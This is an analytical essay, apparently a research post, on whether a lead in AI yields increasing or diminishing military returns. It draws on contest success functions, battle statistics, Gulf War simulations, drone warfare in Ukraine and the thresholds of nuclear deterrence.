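Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a nearly ideal battlefield, where there is nowhere to hide, both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effect, while the logistic form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. One reason is that under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything. Under the logistic form, it keeps a small chance of winning, or a small share of the spoils, because even an unopposed conqueror cannot find and seize everything.

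### Where increasing returns stop

Hirshleifer also preferred the logistic form because its inflection point, where the curve is steepest, lies at parity ($S_1 = S_2$). He inferred from military experience that a side gains enormously when its forces go from just below the enemy's to just above, so increasing returns should last until parity.

The ratio form does not. Write $r = S_1/S_2$ and hold the rival's strength fixed. The second derivative of $p_1$ is zero where

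$$r = \left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad p_1 = \frac{m-1}{2m}.$$

If $m$ is 1 or less, returns diminish from the first unit. If $m$ is greater than 1, the curve has an inflection point below parity, at 58% of the rival's strength for $m = 2$, 92% for $m = 5$ and 98% for $m = 10$. As $m$ grows without limit, the inflection point approaches parity and the curve becomes a step from certain defeat to certain victory. Hirshleifer identified this limit with Lanchester's equations.

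Other formulas share this property with Tullock's. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) proved that no smooth function that depends only on the ratio of strengths and treats both sides alike can have its inflection at parity. This is because each equal addition of strength is a smaller proportional increase than the one before. Going from 99 units to 100 is a rise of 1.01%, but going from 100 to 101 is a rise of 1%, so the second unit adds slightly less to the chance of winning.

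The dispute hardly matters for highly decisive contests, because 98% of the rival's strength is almost parity. It matters more when $m$ is small, because the side that is behind may then have diminishing returns too. Hirshleifer's evidence for an inflection at parity was also weak. He cited the saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions, and curves that the retired US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy drew from fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Most of these curves had their inflection slightly away from equal forces, which Dupuy attributed to German units being more effective.

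Under both forms, however, the leader's returns to further strength diminish. Under the logistic form, a small addition of strength raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount at any given gap, but it moves the leader onto a flatter part of the curve and the follower onto a steeper part.

Applying the function to a lead in AI requires converting that lead into military strength. Suppose that each month of lead makes an army 2% stronger, compounding, and that $m = 10$. The logarithm of the strength ratio then grows in proportion to the months of lead, so the chance of winning is a logistic function of months, with its inflection point at parity. A lead of three months gives a 64% chance of winning, six months gives 77% and nine months gives 86%. The successive three-month gains are 14, 12 and 9 percentage points.

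The leader's returns to a military lead in AI can increase only if its strength grows faster than exponentially with the lead. Aschenbrenner's scenario of decades of military progress in a few years might be such a case. Suppose that leads of one to five months make the leader 1%, 4%, 9%, 16% and 25% stronger than its rival. At $m = 10$, its chance of winning rises from 50% with no lead to 52.5%, 59.7%, 70.3%, 81.5% and 90.3%. The monthly gains are 2.5, 7.2, 10.6, 11.2 and 8.8 percentage points, so returns increase until the fourth month and diminish in the fifth.

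### What makes a contest decisive

Jia and Skaperdas explain $m$ as a measure of noise. Suppose that each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and that the better performance wins. If the random factor follows one particular distribution, the chance of winning follows the ratio form exactly. The more the factor varies, the lower $m$ is. If a random term with a related distribution is instead added to strength, the chance of winning follows the logistic form.

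The formula also follows from a model of competition in research. In a survey of contest functions, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) describe a model in which firms run experiments in search of the best design. Each experiment is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the firm with the best result wins the prize. Every experiment is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the experiments, which is the ratio form with $m = 1$. A firm that runs twice as many experiments as its only rival wins two thirds of the time, and one that runs 10% more wins 52% of the time.

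In this model, an advantage in the scale of research has diminishing returns from the start. The same would be true for AI developers if extra computing power only gave them more draws from a common pool of ideas. If it let them draw from a better pool, or if earlier results improved later experiments, a lead in computing power would be worth more.

### Estimates from battles

Hwang estimated the functions from two sets of battles. The first covers 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and measures strength by the number of men on each side. The second has 188 observations from the Second World War and uses the ratio of the two sides' combat power, as calculated by Dupuy. Both sets of estimates adjust for which armies were fighting.

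| | Seventeenth century | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of m | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Outcomes predicted correctly | 68% | 84% |
| Chance of winning with a 10% edge | 52% | 58% |
| Chance of winning with a 2 to 1 edge | 62% | 91% |

The last two rows follow from the estimates of $m$ for armies that are otherwise equal. In the seventeenth century $m$ was significantly below 1, so on this evidence extra men brought diminishing returns even to the smaller army. In the Second World War returns increased until a side had about 84% of its opponent's combat power, and diminished after that. A 10% edge does not come close to deciding a battle in either case.

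The two estimates measure strength differently, so the difference between them may not mean that industrial warfare made battles more decisive. A count of men leaves out their training and weapons, and such errors tend to lower the estimate of $m$. Dupuy's combat power is closer to what the theory requires, but historians who score armies after a battle know who won, and the estimate would be too high if that knowledge affected their scores. Jia and Skaperdas raise this concern about the wider database of battles that Dupuy's organisation compiled, although they cite evidence that the bias is not severe.

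Hwang also compared the ratio and logistic forms on the seventeenth-century data. The ratio form fitted better, but it predicted only slightly more outcomes correctly (68%, against 65% for the logistic form). Hwang then fitted a more general function with an extra parameter that equals 0 for the logistic form and approaches 1 for the ratio form, and estimated this parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. Hwang could not make the same comparison for the Second World War, because the logistic form needs the actual strengths and the data include only their ratio.

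Evidence from other kinds of contest has not settled which form is right. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work on sports results and on experiments in which people compare things in pairs. In that work, researchers could barely distinguish the logistic curve from the similar curve that a normal distribution produces. One review concluded that a proper test would require an unrealistic amount of data.

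Commanders' choices make battles even harder to interpret. Jia and Skaperdas note that a side may hold back troops once it is sure of winning, or stop fighting once its position is hopeless, so the forces and the outcome affect each other. A weak army may also refuse to fight. The records would then include the most lopsided encounters only when the weaker side had some hidden reason for confidence, which would make strength appear to matter less than it does.

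Jia and Skaperdas also report a study by Rotte and Schmidt of which advantages helped attackers win battles from 1600 onwards. Better leadership added 45 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, and better morale or intelligence added about 26 each. Raising the force ratio by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, added about 5. The estimate for better technology was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Technology may still have helped, because armies that meet in battle often have similar weapons, and a historian's score for technology is a crude measure of any gap.

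Computer games avoid some of these problems because the software records exactly what each side brought. *How does size matter for military success* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) compares four contest success functions using 19,229 battles that players fought in a virtual world in January 2011. The function that fit best uses the relative difference, meaning the gap between the two forces in proportion to their size. Ewerhart's proof covers this function, so its inflection cannot be at parity. The sample is far larger than any from real wars, but players do not die when they lose a battle, and they may take fights that a general would avoid.

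### When success feeds on success

A model of a single contest understates the value of a lead if winning makes a side stronger in the next contest. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argued that winning does have this effect, so one power will probably come to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

In a simple model, two powers fight over all their combined resources, divide them according to the ratio form with exponent $m$, and then fight again with their new shares. If one side starts with $r$ times the other's resources, it has $r^m$ times as much after one round and $r^{m^2}$ times as much after two. Any lead therefore grows if $m > 1$, stays the same if $m = 1$, and shrinks if $m < 1$.

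With Hwang's estimate of 3.42 for the Second World War, a 10% lead in resources grows to 39% after one round. The leader has three times its rival's resources after two rounds and 45 times after three. With the seventeenth-century estimate of 0.70, the same lead shrinks to 7%, 5% and 3% after one, two and three rounds. Returns to an initial lead can therefore be very large over several rounds even when they diminish within each round.

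These figures overstate the speed, since few wars put everything at stake. If each round redistributes only a tenth of the resources, a lead grows or shrinks more slowly, but the critical value of $m$ is still 1. The critical value rises if the weaker side regains some resources between rounds. Suppose each round again puts all resources at stake, but a fifth of them are then divided equally, perhaps because both economies recover or because other countries support the weaker side. Small leads then die out unless $m$ exceeds 1.25.

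The long-run result also depends on whether a very weak side can survive. *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* describes a model in which every group, however weak, has at least a minimum chance of avoiding defeat. Both hegemony and a balance of power can then persist.

### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

So far the two sides' strengths have been fixed, but each side also decides how much to commit. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper assumes that each side maximises its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its forces. Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form was that neither peace nor one side's submission can last under it. If neither side commits anything and they share the prize, the smallest possible force raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the logistic form, the first unit adds only $k/4$ to that chance. If a unit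 of force costs 1, neither side arms if the prize is worth $4/k$ or less to it, which is 100 when $k = 0.04$.

Ewerhart completed the analysis for the logistic form and similar functions. Any given stakes, costs and abilities lead to exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would change alone, and it takes one of four forms.

| Equilibrium | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
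| Peace | Commits nothing | Commits nothing |
| Submission | Commits a fixed force | Commits nothing |
| Insurgency | Commits a fixed force | Commits nothing at most times but sometimes attacks with a larger force |
| War | Varies its force unpredictably | Varies its force unpredictably |

Which of them applies depends on each side's stake in winning, multiplied by the effectiveness of its units and divided by their cost. Better technology therefore affects behaviour in the same way as a more valuable prize. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100, $k = 0.04$, and they are at peace, each with an expected payoff of 50. If AI makes one side's units 10% more effective, that side arms and the other submits. The leader's chance of winning rises to 65%, but its forces cost about 14, so its payoff rises by less than 1. The follower's payoff falls by 15.

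A larger edge is more profitable. If the leader's units are four times as effective, its chance of winning is 93% and its payoff is 77, while the follower's is 7. The chance of winning rises most steeply when the edge is small, but the leader's net gain grows slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

Complete submission is much harder to achieve when the follower has more to lose. If both sides value the prize at 200, the leader's units must be about 19 times as effective before the follower gives up. At 15 times, resistance continues as an insurgency. The leader keeps a force equal to 125 of the follower's units, while the follower commits no units about 98.5% of the time and attacks with 169 the rest of the time.

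A side that can field any given force at a lower total cost than its rival can still lose. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) constructs a case in which the rival commits so much that catching up would cost more than the improved chance of winning is worth. The paper also proves that a sufficiently large cost advantage always makes a side more successful than its rival.

Ewerhart uses history to illustrate how technology moves countries between the four equilibria. Superior ships helped the Vikings turn peace into other peoples' submission, and the atomic bomb helped turn war with Japan into Japan's submission. Technology that the weaker side can afford has the opposite effect. When the fur trade brought firearms to Native Americans in the seventeenth century, submission could give way to insurgency and then to war. Cheap drones might do the same for a country behind in AI.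 These examples don't test the model, but Ewerhart found it much harder to think of a conflict that an advance in weapons had ended peacefully.

Uncertainty helps keep the peace in this model. Less noise means a larger $k$, and peace requires that neither side value the prize at more than $4/k$. If AI doubled $k$ by making battles more predictable, the most valuable prize that two equal rivals would not fight over would be worth half as much.

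## What past and present wars show about technological superiority

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. It reports that the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

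Some of these figures compare unlike things. The U.S. Department of Defense lists 147 American battle deaths and 145 from other causes, which add up to 292. The figure of 292 therefore seems to leave out America's allies and include people who did not die in battle. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 dead among the coalition's 795,000 troops.

Nobody knows how many Iraqis died in the 1991 Gulf War. A survey for the US Air Force estimated 10,000 to 12,000 deaths in the air campaign and up to 10,000 in the ground war, according to Frontline's *Iraqi Death Toll*. *The Wages of War* puts deaths in the ground war at 8,000 to 10,500. John Heidenrich, a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, thought the total might be as low as 1,500, according to The Independent. With 240 coalition dead, the ratio of Iraqi to coalition deaths could be anything from 6 to 1 to more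 than 90 to 1.

The tank figures combine losses from the ground war with losses from the six weeks of bombing before it, which destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks. A fairer comparison covers only VII Corps, the coalition force that fought Iraq's elite Republican Guard. Biddle estimates that it destroyed up to 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, which is still a ratio of about 70 to 1. In Lanchester's aimed-fire equations, two forces of equal size produce such a ratio only if one is about 36 times as effective as the other.

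Aschenbrenner is right that the result was lopsided, but wrong to deny that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. In several of the most one-sided battles, coalition troops did only match the Iraqis in number or were outnumbered. But we can't tell from the war whether the twentieth year of a technological lead was worth more than the tenth, or how much of the result came from technology.

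### Technology and mistakes

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory over its Arab neighbours. Even the best published forecast of coalition losses was three times too high. Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued that losses were so low because technology and skill multiply each other's effects. American weapons could do more damage than any earlier weapons to an enemy who made mistakes, and the Iraqis made many.

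Two of the Republican Guard's mistakes were especially damaging. The Guard piled sand around its tanks on the surface, instead of digging them into the ground and hiding the soil as Western armies do. The piles were the only features in a flat desert, so American gunners could see where to shoot, and tank rounds went straight through the sand. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Iraqi crews had learned from weeks of bombing to stay out of their tanks, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

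At the Battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, American cavalry attacked a Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and the Americans lost one to enemy fire. Researchers recorded the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, and Biddle used the simulation to change one thing at a time. He could correct the Iraqis' two mistakes, or remove the Americans' thermal sights (which detect heat through dust and darkness) and their control of the air.

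| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | about 2 |
| No warning only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | almost 50 |
| Both | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Air supremacy only | 39 |
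| Both | Neither | 40 |

In that run, the Americans lost almost 50 of their roughly 68 armoured vehicles, which would have wrecked the force. Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30, so the loss ratio dropped from 43 to 1 in the Americans' favour to less than 1 to 1. The Americans did worse when they had all their technology and the defender made neither mistake than when they had neither technology and the Iraqis made both.

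These runs give a rough idea of the returns to technology, at least for one battle. Against Iraqis who make both mistakes, the Americans lose 40 vehicles with neither technology, 16 with one (thermal sights alone and air supremacy alone gave about the same losses) and 2 with both. The first technology saves 24 vehicles and the second saves 14, so returns diminish when measured in vehicles saved. But the first cuts American losses by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of 8, so returns increase when measured by the loss ratio. The same thing happened with missile salvos.

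Returns to the defender's skill increase by either measure. If the defender corrects only one mistake, the Americans lose at most three more vehicles, but they lose almost 48 more if it corrects both. Either mistake alone was enough to lose the battle. The Americans could find tanks in the open at long range with thermal sights, even if the tank crews were ready, and they could drive up to well-hidden tanks and destroy them at close range if the crews were absent.

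The attackers needed skill too. When Biddle kept both technologies and both Iraqi mistakes but spread the American formation out, as a poorly trained unit might, American losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25. The Americans arrived in small groups, one after another, and each group could not destroy enough of the defenders before coming into the remaining defenders' view.

A simulation depends on its designers' assumptions, but Biddle has other evidence. Two US Marine divisions fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with modern M1A1 tanks usually lost mock battles to a highly skilled opponent with simulated Soviet T-72s, the type that Iraq's best units used. The Marines' record is the stronger evidence because they fought a real enemy, while the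 training centre's opponent fights on the same ground all year and knows it far better than visiting units do.

### The critics, and an enemy of equal skill

Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered several critics, including Daryl Press, who had argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough without the other. Press pointed to the Burqan oil field, where lightly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi rounds failed to stop M1A1s at close range. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, so Burqan is weak evidence about attacks on prepared positions. He also argued that the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin were not skilled, since at least 76 of their tanks scored only 4 to 11 hits in total at point-blank range. Even so, they knocked out four M1A1s by hitting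 the thinner armour on the sides and rear.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions, because Press wanted to explain the rout itself and Biddle the near absence of coalition losses. A government that wonders whether it would win a war may care more about Press's question, and Biddle agrees that the coalition's victory surprised nobody. However, the simulation counts against Press even on his own question, because the American force at 73 Easting would have lost most of its vehicles to a skilled defender.

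Other critics thought Biddle had neglected air power or the coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. In *The Perfect Enemy*, John Mueller stressed Iraqi morale, which he thought other accounts had ignored. Low morale explains the easy advance through the border defences, where Iraqi conscripts surrendered in large numbers, better than it explains the Republican Guard's defeat. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the crews of at least 600 probably fought back. At 73 Easting the Guard counterattacked after losing its positions, and most prisoners surrendered only after the battle was over.

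If Biddle is right, new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little when two skilled armies meet. The Gulf War would then be a poor guide to a war between the United States and China, unless one of them were as careless as Iraq. Biddle accepts, though, that an army with the weapons of 1991 would be in serious trouble against one with the weapons of 2091. Aschenbrenner expects AI to produce a gap of that kind, and evidence from wars fought across a technological gap of 20 or 30 years cannot rule that out.

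AI is also a technology that could improve skill. An army could use it to plan attacks, train crews and aim guns, as well as to design better weapons. If effectiveness is the product of technology and skill, AI that raises both by 10% raises effectiveness by 21%, and AI that raises both by 20% raises it by 44%, so the second 10-point increase adds slightly more than the first.

The weaker side might gain even more from AI. The Iraqis' mistakes were elementary, and a one-word radio message would have corrected one of them. An AI system a year behind the best might be good enough to notice that the forward observers have not reported. If so, AI would prevent many of the mistakes that made American technology so effective in 1991, even in an army whose AI never caught up.

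### What hundreds of battles show

Studies with larger samples help to separate the effect of technology from luck and the peculiarities of one war, but they measure technology badly. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002), which covers battles from 1600 to 1973, found no clear effect of better technology. It concludes that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout, contrary to the recent emphasis on technology.

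Michael Beckley reached a different result in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010). In 381 battles fought since 1900, attackers that were richer relative to the defender suffered fewer casualties for each one they inflicted, which was his measure of success. The relationship was significant at the 1% level. He measured relative wealth as the attacker's share of the two countries' combined income per head, so an attacker with three times the defender's income per head scores 0.75.

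The relationship also survived several checks, in which Beckley dropped the most unequal pairs of countries, counted only one battle per pair per month, and replaced income with energy use or with iron and steel production per head. The first check matters most here, because the relationship should have disappeared without the extreme cases if wealth helped only beyond some large threshold. Even a modest lead in development seems to bring some advantage, although this does not show whether each further increase in the lead adds more or less than the last.

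Income per head is a proxy for several things. Rich countries have better weapons, healthier soldiers, more spare parts and more money for training. This makes Beckley's result easier to reconcile with Biddle's, because a country that leads in both technology and skill benefits from their interaction. It also means that nobody can use the data to isolate the effect of technology. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that income per head was the best single predictor of who won, but Beckley measured casualties, and an army can inflict more casualties than it suffers and still lose the battle.

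The data come from the database that Dupuy's organisation compiled. In 1984, reviewers checked 159 of its entries and found 67% of them wrong. The Army and later researchers corrected many errors, but some surely remain. Random errors are more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one, so they cast more doubt on findings of no effect than on Beckley's.

Biddle argued in a 2004 book that the usual measures of military strength predict outcomes no better than a coin toss. Beckley objects that Biddle compared casualty ratios, which reflect the quality of troops, with measures of the quantity of resources. Countries with huge populations often use numbers in place of quality. Beckley quotes a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but Finland could still lose if Russia sent more than ten soldiers for each Finn.

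The outcomes of whole wars are an even worse test. The materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars, but governments, like weak armies, tend to avoid fights they are certain to lose. War records therefore miss part of the value of a technological lead, because they leave out cases where the lead was large enough to make an opponent concede without fighting.

*The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) predicted wars and disputes among great powers better by subtracting from each country's resources what it spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. The subtraction can make a small economic lead look large. Suppose two countries each produce 100 and need 80 for their own populations. If AI raises one country's output by 10% and its needs stay the same, its surplus rises by half, from 20 to 30. Each extra unit of output still adds one unit of surplus, so marginal returns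 are constant, as they are for the firm that pays fixed costs.

Some of the most lopsided battles in history were fought with weapons that only one side had. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim guns killed 11,000 Sudanese and lost 49 of its own soldiers, by the figures Beckley uses. The British advantage came from the gap between the two armies' weapons. Sixteen years later, both sides in Europe had machine guns, and neither could advance because the guns mainly helped whoever was defending.

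### Ukraine and Gaza

The war since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how quickly a technological gap can close when both sides can adapt. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, because the Russians had learned to jam its guidance.

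Drones went through the same cycle. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. Both Ukraine and Russia later flew drones that trailed a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

When a weapon works for only six weeks, innovating faster brings diminishing returns. Suppose each new weapon starts with a 70% hit rate that falls in a straight line to 6% over six weeks, and a side can replace it at any point with another that starts at 70%. Replacing it every six weeks gives an average hit rate of 38%, every three weeks gives 54%, and every week and a half gives 62%. The first doubling of speed adds 16 percentage points and the second adds 8. If the enemy's countermeasures also arrive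 twice as fast, the first doubling leaves the average at 38%.

This arithmetic assumes that each new weapon is different from the last but no better. It would not apply to an AI that kept finding weapons with higher starting hit rates, or ones that an enemy could not jam at all. Excalibur was also unusually easy to counter because it depended on a weak signal from space, whereas an enemy cannot defeat a better engine or thicker armour by changing its radio equipment.

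AI has helped drones keep working despite jamming. Onboard software can recognise a target and steer towards it after the drone loses contact with its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is one of the few figures that isolate what AI adds, since the airframe and explosive stay the same. The software adds less where nobody is jamming, because a good pilot already hits more often there.

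The contribution of AI in Gaza is much harder to isolate. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until early 2023, said that intelligence officers used to identify about 50 targets a year there, and that an AI system identified 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. That is more than 700 times the earlier rate. But a list of targets is useful only to a force that can strike them, and Israel already controlled the air over Gaza and watched it constantly. Its opponent had no air force or serious air defences.

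Finding targets faster also did not bring a quick victory. The war lasted from Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 until the ceasefire of October 2025, and Hamas survived. One reason may be that many of the extra targets were less valuable than the first 50. Some may not have been valid targets at all, but a count would still include them. A 700-fold gain in one step of the chain from capability to value can therefore lead to a far smaller gain at the end.

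### Whether an army can use its technology

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but gained less from it than its rivals did. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains that the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, so it wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

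Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Reorganisation is often harder for the leading military, whose senior officers rose through the old system. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, threatened nobody's career and met little resistance. The X-47B, an autonomous drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier, lost its funding, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic politics. He notes that the fighter pilots who run the US Air Force have been similarly slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft.

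Danzig's image of the wired jaw fits these cases. Another expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought officials had enough information about AI but did not believe it "viscerally". Pruet and colleagues compare the present with the early use of electricity, when factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Most of the benefit came after owners redesigned the factory.

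In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the data that predictions need and the judgement that decides what to do with them. Both are scarce in war, because enemies hide or falsify data and commanders disagree about their aims. More recent AI systems do much more than predict and can supply some of the judgement themselves, but they still need reliable information about the enemy and someone with the authority to set their goals.

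Suppose a military's effectiveness is $\sqrt{A \times O}$, where $A$ is the quality of its AI and $O$ is its ability to use it. An army that quadruples $A$ without changing $O$ becomes twice as effective, and must quadruple $A$ again to double its effectiveness a second time. A rival with half the $A$ and twice the $O$ is equally effective. If the leader raises $A$ and $O$ together, effectiveness rises in proportion, without diminishing returns. AI could speed up the reorganisation needed to raise $O$ by writing software and training staff, but it cannot promote officers who understand AI or retire those who do not.

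## Thresholds: nuclear deterrence, missile defence and cyber operations

A country with nuclear weapons can respond to a conventional defeat by threatening to destroy one of the attacker's cities, provided that some of its weapons survive the attacker's first strike. Iraq had no such option against the United States in 1991. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack is called a second-strike capability. Even a very large lead in conventional weapons gives a country little advantage over a rival with this capability.

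The political scientist James Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), gives the example of North Korea. It has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it fairly safe from invasion, and it has kept building warheads even though America has thousands more.

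Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. A country can protect something this way only if it cares enough about it to risk its own cities. Better conventional forces still help against countries without nuclear weapons, and sometimes in disputes with nuclear powers over marginal territory.

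### A floor and a step

Suppose an attacker values a prize at 100 and would lose 2,000 if any nuclear warhead reached its cities. If it wins the conventional war with probability $p$ and suffers retaliation with probability $r$, attacking is worth

$$100p - 2000r,$$

so it gains only if $r$ is below $p/20$. An attacker with an even chance of winning can tolerate a 2.5% risk of retaliation, and one with a 90% chance can tolerate 4.5%. If the real risk is 50%, neither should attack, and the better army has gained its owner nothing. But if the side with the 90% chance could also remove the risk of retaliation, its payoff would jump from 0 to 90. Unlike a smooth convex curve, a step like this can make nine months of lead worth nothing and the tenth worth nearly everything.

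### When every part must succeed

A disarming attack has to deal with every weapon. If it consists of $n$ independent parts and each succeeds with probability $q$, the whole succeeds with probability

$$P = q^n.$$

A missile defence that stops each warhead with 99% probability has a 0.004% chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads. That chance rises to 37% if the defence stops each warhead with 99.9% probability, and to 90% at 99.99%. The same calculation applies to a long task in which any mistake causes failure, such as a 100-step cyber operation.

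| Reliability of each part | All of 100 parts succeed | All of 1,000 parts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Both curves are convex in reliability all the way to 100%, because the slope, $nq^{n-1}$, keeps rising. In the 100-step task, each extra tenth of a percentage point of reliability adds an average of 4.8 points to the chance of success between 99% and 99.5%, and 7.5 points between 99.5% and 99.9%. The last tenth, from 99.9% to 100%, adds 9.5 points.

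The curves become S-shaped if the horizontal axis counts how many times the failure rate has halved. If the failure rate is $1 - q = e^{-z}$, equal steps in $z$ are equal proportional cuts in failures. When failures are rare, $P$ is close to $\exp(-n e^{-z})$, which has its inflection where the expected number of failures, $n e^{-z}$, is one. Returns increase up to that point and diminish after it. The inflection comes at 99% reliability for 100 parts and 99.9% for 1,000, and in both cases the chance of complete success is then 37%. For the 100-step task, successive halvings of the failure rate from 4% to 0.125% raise the chance of complete success by 12, 23, 24, 17 and 10 percentage points.

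Suppose that a missile defence starts by missing 10% of 1,000 warheads and that each month of AI lead halves its failure rate. After four months it has a 0.2% chance of stopping every warhead. Over the next six months that chance rises to 4%, 21%, 46%, 68%, 82% and 91%. Even 91% is too low for the attacker with the 90% chance of conventional victory, who can tolerate only a 4.5% risk of retaliation. For this attacker, a lead of up to 11 months is worth nothing, and leads of 12, 13 and 14 months are worth 42, 66 and 78.

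A defender who doubles its warheads, or adds an equal number of decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real ones, delays the attacker by one month in this example. A small arsenal offers much less protection. Against 20 warheads, the bend comes at an interception rate of 95%, and a defence that intercepts each warhead with 99% probability has an 82% chance of stopping all of them.

The attacker can also combine a first strike with missile defence, which then has to stop only the warheads that the strike misses. If the strike destroys each warhead with probability 99% and the defence stops 99% of the survivors, each warhead gets through with probability 0.01%. Against about 1,000 warheads, the combination would let none through 90% of the time, whereas either method alone would almost certainly let at least one through.

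That result depends on the failures being independent, and they would not be. Warheads on a submarine survive or sink together, and one submarine can carry as many as 200. If a single fully loaded submarine escaped, a 99% defence would stop all its warheads only 13% of the time. A shared fault in the defence's software could do even more damage, and a country cannot find it by rehearsing against 1,000 real warheads.

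### Whether AI could find the submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most large arsenals to destroy, because the attacker has to find them first. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years past the level expected when that submarine retires.

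AI might make submarines easier to find by improving magnetic sensors. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances. AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make these sensors easier to deploy. But at long range the disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive finds the same hull only about twice as far away. Sensitivity could therefore improve quickly while detection range grows much more slowly.

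Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offers a real but incremental improvement. None of these technologies seriously threatens today's well-hidden submarines in the near term. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the technologies used to hunt missile submarines can also protect them. Russia and China, for example, keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and underwater drones could guard them.

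In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why submarines are so hard to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide. A navy under threat could also play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy doubts the Navy could ever have found them all at once.

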